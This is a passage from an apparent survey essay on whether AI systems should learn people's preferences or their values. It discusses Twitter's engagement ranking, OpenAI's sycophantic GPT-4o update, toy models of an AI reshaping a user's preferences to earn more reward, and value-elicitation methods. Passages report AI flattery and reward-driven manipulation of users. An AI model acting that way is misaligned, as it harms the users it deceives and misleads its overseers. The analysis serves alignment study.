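The comparison with Hume fits only partly. What Ben wants is arguably a fact about him, just as his beliefs are, though it is hard to observe. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" appears more clearly in the step from what Ben wants to what someone should do for him. If a brain scan proved that Ben would rather have salad, someone would still have to decide whether that is a reason to bring him a salad when he has asked for cake. Normative assumptions about error help determine what Ben wants, but whether to act on it is a separate question.

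### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted to see

Designers could ignore these gaps if people nearly always endorsed what they chose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The platform's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on, in effect treating engagement as revealed preference.

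In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's decisions about whom to follow. The user then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

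The differences below are measured in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| What users reported | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's political opponents or other out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
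| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm's timeline. But the algorithm chose political tweets that users said they wanted less. Users still slightly preferred its selection overall, and it made them feel a little happier, by 0.12. The study therefore shows that engagement can mislead about one kind of content, and that an average over all content can hide this, but not that engagement is useless as evidence of what people want.

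The audit covered a fairly young group at one point in time, so it doesn't establish any lasting harm. Democrats made up 56 per cent of the group, compared with 43 per cent of Twitter users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on people's general hostility to the other party.

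Users' ratings don't measure what is good for them either. The researchers re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by how much that person wanted to see them. Anger and partisanship fell, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. If a platform switched from clicks to ratings, people might get a calmer feed that they endorse but learn even less from it about those who disagree with them. The result might be different with a larger pool of tweets.

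### When longer sessions mean less value

One explanation for results like these is that platforms profit from attention whether or not users are happy. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a platform that cared only about its users could go wrong in the same way if it treated engagement as preference.

In their model a user reads items one at a time. The user's reflective side, which they call system 2, gets an average value *v* from each item until, at some random point, it has had enough. Each item also costs 1, the value of doing something else. An impulsive side, system 1, reacts faster. With probability *p* an item hooks the user, who then goes on to the next one whether or not system 2 has had enough. If system 2 wants *N* items on average, and the hooks keep working after that with the same probability, it follows that

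average session length = N + p / (1 − p)

average net value = N(v − 1) − p / (1 − p)

Suppose *v* is 1.5 and a platform compares two redesigns of its feed:

| Feed | Items wanted, N | Chance of being hooked, p | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| More gripping | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 13 | 0.5 | 14 | 5.5 |

Both redesigns lengthen the average session from 11 items to 14, so they would score the same in an experiment that measured only session length, even though one makes users better off and the other reduces their benefit by three quarters. If the platform pushed *p* above five sixths in the more gripping feed, the average visit would leave the user worse off. System 2 decides whether to open the app, so the user would then quit abruptly, after sessions had grown to about 15 items. People who delete an app they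 had been using for hours a day seem to fit this pattern.

The model contains no data about real users, so it can't show how often platforms make this error. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, as they openly state, that system 2's values are the ones that count. That is reasonable for potato chips, but it is a judgement about which side of a person to serve, and they did not infer it from anyone's behaviour.

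### A chatbot update that users rated well

A rating seems closer to a considered judgement than a click does. Yet an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more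 weight to the users' reactions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about causes than the Twitter audit, because it is a company's early report on several changes released together, including changes to the chatbot's memory, and no controlled comparison isolates the effect of the ratings. It is more useful for showing how people come to recognise an error that their measurements favoured. Users' reactions after the release helped to expose the problem. But OpenAI could call the earlier favourable reactions misleading only because it already held that its model shouldn't flatter people, a principle it had written into its specification for the model's behaviour.

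### AI that changes the preferences it is scored on

In the cases so far, the person's preferences stayed the same while the system learned about them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the system can change what the person wants. In its model, the person has a current reward function, which each of the AI's actions may change.

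Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. He scores the first one it shows him at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it keeps growing. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. From then on Bob gets what he wants, so a model fitted to his later choices would not show that anything had gone wrong.

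The obvious remedy is to change which of Bob's preferences count. Four of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare have these results if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories:

| Whose scores count | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
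| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Those of every Bob he might become, who must all find the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone |

Training a recommender system on clicks resembles the first rule, and training a chatbot on people's judgements of finished answers resembles the second. Training on judgements may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since winning over the rater is one way to get a good score. Both comparisons simplify how these systems work.

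Counting Bob's starting preferences gives the right result here, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule tells the AI to keep him a conspiracy theorist and to convert him back if he loses interest. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score every step at −10.

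Requiring every possible Bob to agree is safer, but it often permits only inaction. This rule would work poorly for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they hope to change. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight rules either encourage influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be very useful.

These are toy cases, which show what could happen but not how often it does. They matter for premise (4) because the AI has nothing left to learn. It knows every reward function Bob could have and how its actions would change them. If the AI took Bob running instead of showing him conspiracy theories, and he dreaded it at first but came to love it, the numbers could be identical, but most people would think the AI had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may not be identifiable from the formal structure alone. They remain cautiously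 optimistic, because people help friends whose tastes are changing without a theory of how to do it.

### Counting only informed preferences

Defenders of preference-based welfare have long replied that only some preferences count. The economist John Harsanyi counted those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. The philosopher Richard Brandt similarly asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want governments to "nudge" people towards better decisions, appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

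Asking what people would choose if they knew the relevant facts works for the American visitor to Britain, who would have waited if he had noticed the traffic coming from the right. It also works for households that buy electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff, since the electricity is the same and they presumably prefer to pay less. We can test the answer by telling people what they were missing and seeing whether they choose differently.

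Infante and colleagues accept cases like the tariff, but they argue that many inconsistent choices don't come from faulty reasoning. In a well-known experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already been given one and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could end up with the same things, so the difference looks irrational. But it doesn't show whether $3.12 was too low or $7.12 too high, and it is hard to think of a fact about mugs that would settle this.

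They develop the point with a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. To find Joe's true preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect intelligence, self-control and knowledge. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find no fact that settles how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If so, he can follow his inclination towards whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. If rationality required a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and there is no reason to think Joe already had that ranking.

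Infante and colleagues conclude that economists who try to "purify" preferences assume that each person has an inner rational agent, who would choose without error if human psychology didn't interfere. They find this psychologically implausible because sound reasoning is also a mental process, which psychologists have to explain just as they explain errors.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) answers that purification needs no such inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality (roughly, reasoning well) from structural rationality (roughly, having attitudes that fit together). Under the structural notion, an economist can ask what a person's preferences would be if they were coherent, without assuming that some part of the person's mind has already worked them out.

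That is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but the mugs remain a problem. To be coherent, a student must settle on one value for the mug, but that value could be $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between. Informed preferences therefore give an AI a standard for mistakes about facts, but they help much less when someone weighs the same facts differently on different occasions. Ben's case is of this second kind if he already knows everything relevant about cake.

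### Setting aside only suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel try to do without hidden preferences. They call option A *unambiguously chosen* over option B if the person never picks B when A is available, whatever the time of day, the order of the menu or any other feature of the situation. Ben picks cake in the evening and salad when he orders in the morning, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. If he never picks liver when cake is available, cake is unambiguously chosen over liver. An assistant then shouldn't serve him liver when it could serve cake.

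This relation can't run in a circle. Suppose A were unambiguously chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. A person offered all three couldn't pick B, because A is available, or C, because B is available, or A, because C is available. But she has to pick something, so the circle is impossible. Maurice's choices between pairs of holidays did run in a circle, but he must also choose when all three are on offer. If he then goes to Rome, home is no longer unambiguously chosen over Rome, which breaks the circle. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other relation that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options than this one.

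Bernheim and Rangel also have to prevent redescription, or "cake chosen in the evening" would count as a separate option. They suggest asking what changes when somebody else does the choosing. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for Ana, but "chosen by Ben in the evening" is no longer true of a cake that an assistant picks, so it belongs to the situation. This test works well for times and menus. It is less clear how to apply it to the polite guest, for whom choosing the small apple herself may be part of what matters. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to draw the line between option and situation in different places.

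So far no choice counts as a mistake. To allow for mistakes, they set aside choices made in situations where the person probably misunderstood the options. The visitor's step into the road is suspect because he wasn't attending to the traffic. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated drug use causes the brain's system for forecasting rewards to malfunction around cues associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made near those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. A mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in other situations.

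This method probably needs the fewest assumptions to give a model of choices some normative content. It requires no utility function and uses the person's other choices as the standard for error. But deciding which choices to set aside requires evidence beyond the choices themselves, about attention, memory or the brain. The method also helps little when people understand their options and still choose inconsistently, as Twitter users may when they click on an angry tweet and then say they don't want such tweets.

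Asking people which of their choices they want others to respect doesn't settle the matter either, because their answer is itself a choice made at a particular time. If Ben answers in the morning, he is again choosing at a distance from the cake, so his answer can't show whether distance improves his judgement. Bernheim and Rangel point out that some people trust the earlier choice because temptation is absent, while others trust the later one because people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them.

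### The case for leaving people's choices alone

A person can oppose paternalism without claiming that people choose well. Bernheim and Rangel hold that a person's choices should guide those who act on their behalf because the choices are that person's own, whether or not they reflect anything deeper. How Ana travels to work is up to her, even if her choice makes her slightly less happy.

Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly runs into serious conceptual difficulties, as does inferring it from choices. For instance, people's reports of how satisfied they are with their lives depend on what they happen to be thinking about when asked. An AI that overrules Ana's choices in favour of her measured happiness may still be using an unreliable guide to what is good for her.

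Overruling people's choices also raises a question of honesty. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child wants a real pleasure and isn't making an error, and the parent doesn't pretend otherwise. An assistant that swaps Ben's cake for salad and calls this his true preference is also overruling him, but it presents this as obedience. A company that trains a theory of mistakes into its assistant also applies it to every user, whereas a parent's theory of what is good for people affects one family.

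Hausman and Brynn Welch add that influencing people through their psychological weaknesses, unlike giving them reasons, reduces their control over their own evaluations, even if it benefits them. Together, these arguments seem decisive for an adult choosing dinner. An assistant that thinks Ben will regret the cake can tell him so, but should then bring it.

Learned models of human preferences are harder to apply when the system's behaviour determines what people choose. Sunstein and Thaler give the example of a cafeteria director who has to put something at the front of the counter. If customers take whatever is there, an instruction to give them what they would choose anyway doesn't help the director. A feed has to put some tweet first, and a chatbot has to word its answer somehow, so their designers always face the same problem.

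An opponent of paternalism can sensibly advise the director to let customers decide how to arrange the counter, much as Twitter users could switch to the chronological timeline, or to arrange it without trying to produce any particular choice. Neither policy maximises a score computed from what people choose. A system trained to maximise clicks searches for the arrangement that gets the most clicks, and if it can change people's tastes, it searches among those as well. Maximising such a score may look like the objective closest to respecting people's choices, but respect for choice does not support it.

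A machine also cannot learn that respect from choices alone. A complete record of Ana's mornings would contain every journey she made, but not the principle that her journeys are hers to decide. A designer would have to add that principle to the model, just as a designer would have to add the judgment that Ben's cake was a mistake.

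## Using values, norms and roles in place of preferences

Several critics of preference learning conclude that if designers must add principles and theories of error to a preference model before it can guide an AI, they might do better to aim the AI at those principles directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state this view most fully. They treat people's preferences as evidence of what they value and deny that an AI's goal should be to satisfy those preferences.

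### Rankings without reasons

Philosophers call an evaluative concept thin if applying it conveys little more than approval or disapproval, and thick if it also describes the thing evaluated. As Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, "good" and "bad" are thin, while "cruel" and "honest" are thick. Calling a remark cruel condemns it and indicates what was wrong with it.

Preference is a thin concept. "Ana prefers tea" ranks tea above something else, but it could mean that she tends to choose tea, that she likes it more or that she judges it better overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue from this roughly as follows:

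1. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why.
2. People construct their preferences from values and other reasons.
3. Different reasons can produce the same ranking and then lead to different choices when new options appear.
4. A model of rankings alone therefore won't show how a person's preferences extend to new cases in ways that the person would endorse.
5. Preferences can serve as evidence of people's values, but an AI's target should be something else.

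The argument is right about a bare list of rankings. If Ana takes the bus on wet days because her employer pays the fare, she may start cycling in the rain when the employer stops paying. No list of her past choices would predict this. Step (4) is weaker for a trained reward model, which scores new cases, though sometimes as badly as the feeding robot's model did.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always rank their options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. Philosophers distinguish this kind of gap in preferences from a tie by imagining a small improvement to one option. If the two options were tied, an extra €100 for moving would make the person prefer to move, but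 most people in this position would presumably still be undecided. A utility function can't represent the gap, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put the reasons for a choice back into the model by dividing a decision into three stages. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value separately, weighs the results against one another as far as possible ("commensurates" them), and then decides what to do.

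Suppose a friend asks Ana what she thinks of his novel, which is bad. She scores each possible reply out of 10 for honesty and for kindness. If the novel is still a draft, he can improve it, so she gives honesty twice the weight of kindness. If it is already in print, she gives kindness four times the weight of honesty.

| Ana's reply | Honesty | Kindness | Total for a draft | Total for a printed book |
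|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise the whole novel | 1 | 8 | 10 | 33 |
| Criticise it gently | 8 | 5 | 21 | 28 |
| Praise only the best chapter | 6 | 8 | 20 | 38 |

At the last stage she picks the reply with the highest total, or perhaps the first acceptable one if her friend is waiting.

An observer who had seen her choose only between the first two replies would know that she criticises drafts and praises printed books, but couldn't predict from that ranking whether she would use the third. The three-stage model predicts that she would use it for a printed book and narrowly reject it for a draft. If she couldn't weigh honesty against kindness at all, the middle stage would leave some replies unranked.

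An ordinary utility function with honesty and kindness as inputs would make the same predictions here, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such functions as a first approximation. But they object that these functions have to rank every pair of options, and that values are more complicated than measurable features. For example, to judge whether a comment would help the novelist, Ana has to work out what he is trying to achieve and whether the comment would bring him closer to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a machine could learn such concepts from choices alone, but think language models may have learned a rough version of them from human writing.

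### Standards for an AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the three-stage model as a description of people, not as a design for machines. They propose that each AI should meet standards suited to its social role. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road, while a general-purpose assistant should match the ideal of a good assistant, which they describe only in outline. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what the user wants and leave hard choices to the user. It would let the user's values change without manipulating them, and might refuse to help the user harm other people.

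Such an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but the standard determines how it uses them. A learned reward function remains suitable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. It becomes more dangerous when one system collects rewards across many tasks, because the system could then earn more reward by steering users towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

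Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback already works partly like this. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more truthful or follows the instructions better, rather than which one they would enjoy. The rater who chose an answer because it cited a study that didn't exist accurately reported which one she liked, but if she was asked which was more truthful, her label was false. Somebody could then correct it, but only if they checked the labels against that standard.

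Under this proposal, the people an AI affects should negotiate these standards. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, a majority vote would allow it, but a fair agreement might give copyright holders a veto. Where people have not reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they would agree to. Whoever works out this hypothetical agreement has a lot of discretion, since the result depends on who is assumed to take part and what each could refuse.

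In Li's hospital example, nurses may emphasise holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. A model trained on their pooled preferences could hide this difference, which separate standards could preserve. Li also warns that negotiation puts the burden on communities to explain what they value. Those without the organisations to do this may do badly, which could worsen existing inequalities.

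### Asking people what they value

Replacing preferences with values requires explaining what a value is, which alignment researchers seldom do. For their review *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The review starts from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique and covers influential papers, so it is not independent evidence that the critique is correct. But it suggests that papers describing a model as "aligned with human values" may mean only that raters preferred its answers.

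*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone who wants to reconnect with an old friend over dinner may look for a restaurant that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something the person cares about beyond getting dinner.

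The researchers recruited 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. An interviewer built on GPT-4 asked what the reply should take into account and what the participant had paid attention to in similar choices. It condensed the answers into a "values card", a list of things to attend to. For the abortion question, one item was whether the girl could find people with more life experience to talk to. About 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

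GPT-4 then wrote stories in which a character moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether the character had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. This "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers picked the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that ranks highly itself.

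About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. For the abortion question, the researchers tracked the value most common among women who had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is an encouraging sign that the method can bring out relevant experience, but the evidence is limited to one value and one question.

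Feeling well represented is weak evidence that a card is accurate, since many people also feel that their horoscope describes them well. Participants also picked the cards they thought would be wise to use for their question, accepting 38.2 per cent of those written for it and 38.3 per cent of those written for the other two questions. The values may carry over to new situations, as Klingefjord and colleagues conclude, but cards vague enough to suit any conversation would produce the same result.

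The graph contained only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when ranking the values. Part of this coherence comes from the method. When two values conflict, Klingefjord and colleagues may assign them to different contexts, much as a theorist can remove Maurice's cycle by splitting "home" in two, or look for a third value that balances both. If neither works, they omit the comparison, which happened about 4 per cent of the time.

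The stories are another weakness. The researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could test this by having GPT-4 also write each story in reverse. If participants approved of both directions, their answers would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than wisdom.

### Limiting what counts as a value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, apply similar ideas to institutions as well as AI systems. They object to the "indiscriminate flexibility" of preferences. A person who puts career before relationships may make the same choices whether the cause is ambition or social pressure, so a record of those choices doesn't distinguish the two. They add that any correction for bias needs a standard from outside the preferences.

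Written principles can be just as flexible. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Three different responses would fit the instruction. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the ideas would do some of both.

Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which limit what counts as a value much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence. A model might exclude criteria that are only a means to something else, such as getting rich. It might accept a norm only if a community practises it, or favour considerations such as honesty that benefit many people in many situations. It might also require a new value to correct an error or omission in an old one. They describe this work as still mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

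These limits exclude some candidates, but applying them takes judgement. A miser may regard a growing fortune as part of a life well lived, and the record of his savings won't show whether wealth is a means or an end for him. A version of Edelman and colleagues' complaint about corrected preferences therefore applies to their own approach. Their advantage is that they state the standard openly and apply it before looking at what people choose, so others can dispute it.

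### Learning how people weigh their values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of named values. Its method learns what each value means in practice from experts' comparisons, and then learns from a person's behaviour how much weight that person gives each value.

In their example, a driver can take a short route through the city, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, or a motorway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts double, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is less efficient. From this choice, an observer could infer only that the driver gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability.

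They tested the method on simulated people. For firefighters who balanced professional caution against saving lives at any cost, it recovered the weights to within 0.002. It did less well with drivers on a map based on Shanghai's roads:

| Value | One driver's true weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.148 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.405 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.447 |

The learned weights led to the same routes, apart from ties, because roads that save time on this map also tend to save fuel. The driver didn't care about sustainability, but no choice of route there would have revealed that. The difference between the learned and true weights would matter if the city opened a fast road that took a lot of fuel to drive. So naming the values doesn't remove the ambiguity that inverse reinforcement learning has with rewards. The simulated people were also designed to satisfy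 the method's main assumptions, including fixed weights and a shared understanding of each value, so the tests don't show how well the method would work on real drivers.

### Values that fit any choice

A model that explains choices by weighted values rules out some behaviour if its list of values is fixed and its weights are positive. Suppose Ana mocks her friend's novel when she could have criticised it gently. If mockery scores 5 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and gentle criticism scores higher on both, no positive weights on these two values can explain her choice.

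But an observer can add wit to the list. More generally, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a value's meaning by a function that gives each option a number, and the definition itself doesn't restrict the function. An observer could therefore give all the weight to a value called "authenticity" that scores 1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for anything else, which is the same kind of utility function as the twitching robot's.

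The worry that a model becomes empty by fitting every choice therefore applies to values as much as to preferences. The three-stage model may be even more prone to this, because an observer can adjust the evaluations, the weights in each context and the decision rule. If the model also leaves some options unranked, it rules out even fewer choices, since a person may choose either of two unranked options without contradicting it.

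As with preferences, a claim that Ana values honesty has content if the observer says in advance what would count against it. For instance, she should be reluctant to lie even when nobody could find out, and should want to know if a friend's praise is insincere. If neither is true, she probably doesn't value honesty much, even if her values card says she does. Values cards suit such tests because they list what a person attends to. A researcher could let participants request facts about the girl considering an abortion before they advise her, and see whether those whose cards mention older mentors ask if she has any. The observer also has to fix the meaning of "honest" separately, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do with experts' comparisons, and not change it afterwards to improve the fit.

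Standards for an AI's role need a different test, because they aren't hypotheses about why people behave as they do. A standard has normative content only if some possible conduct by the AI would violate it. "Show the full price before booking" meets this condition, but "be helpful" hardly does until someone has settled cases like the take-home exam. If designers write the standard before observing the conduct it applies to, the conduct can fall short of it, which is an advantage over an objective that makes every choice count as the best one. But the standard itself may be bad, and people can discover this only through argument and through complaints from those it affects, so it matters a great deal whom the designers consult.

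### Whether values are just more preferences

A defender of preference learning can reply that reasons and norms matter only because people care about them. If Ana wants an assistant that tells the truth and keeps promises, she prefers such an assistant, and Russell's notion of preference is broad enough to include this. On this view, people who negotiate standards for a hospital's AI are expressing preferences about how it should behave.

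The reply is respectable but open to dispute as a claim about where norms get their authority. Many people think it would be wrong to torture an animal even if nobody cared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that standards for AI get their authority from fair agreement, though a defender of the reply can answer that people agree to whatever serves their preferences. Designers can decide what a machine should learn without settling this dispute.

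The reply is true as a claim about modelling. A ranking can cover any reason if the options include it, so "criticising the novel to help" and "criticising the novel to show off" can be ranked separately. But this is redescription again, and if Ana is said to care about whatever would make her choice come out best, the broad notion of preference is as empty as Sen's definitional egoism. To avoid this, the defender has to say which considerations move her, how she weighs them and what would show the account to be wrong. The result would look much like the model that the critics recommend. The defender can even accept that Ana can't rank some options, by giving up the requirement that preferences be complete.

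The two sides still differ over whether to record people's justifications. Edelman and colleagues point out that if one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, a preference model represents this as a difference in taste. Suppose one member of the first group values free speech because open debate exposes errors, and another values it for its own sake. Good evidence that moderation exposes more errors should change the first person's mind but not the second's. A ranking of complete futures could capture this difference only by including how each person would respond to every possible piece of evidence, information nobody could collect. A short statement of each person's reasons would convey most of the difference, and each person could check and correct their own.
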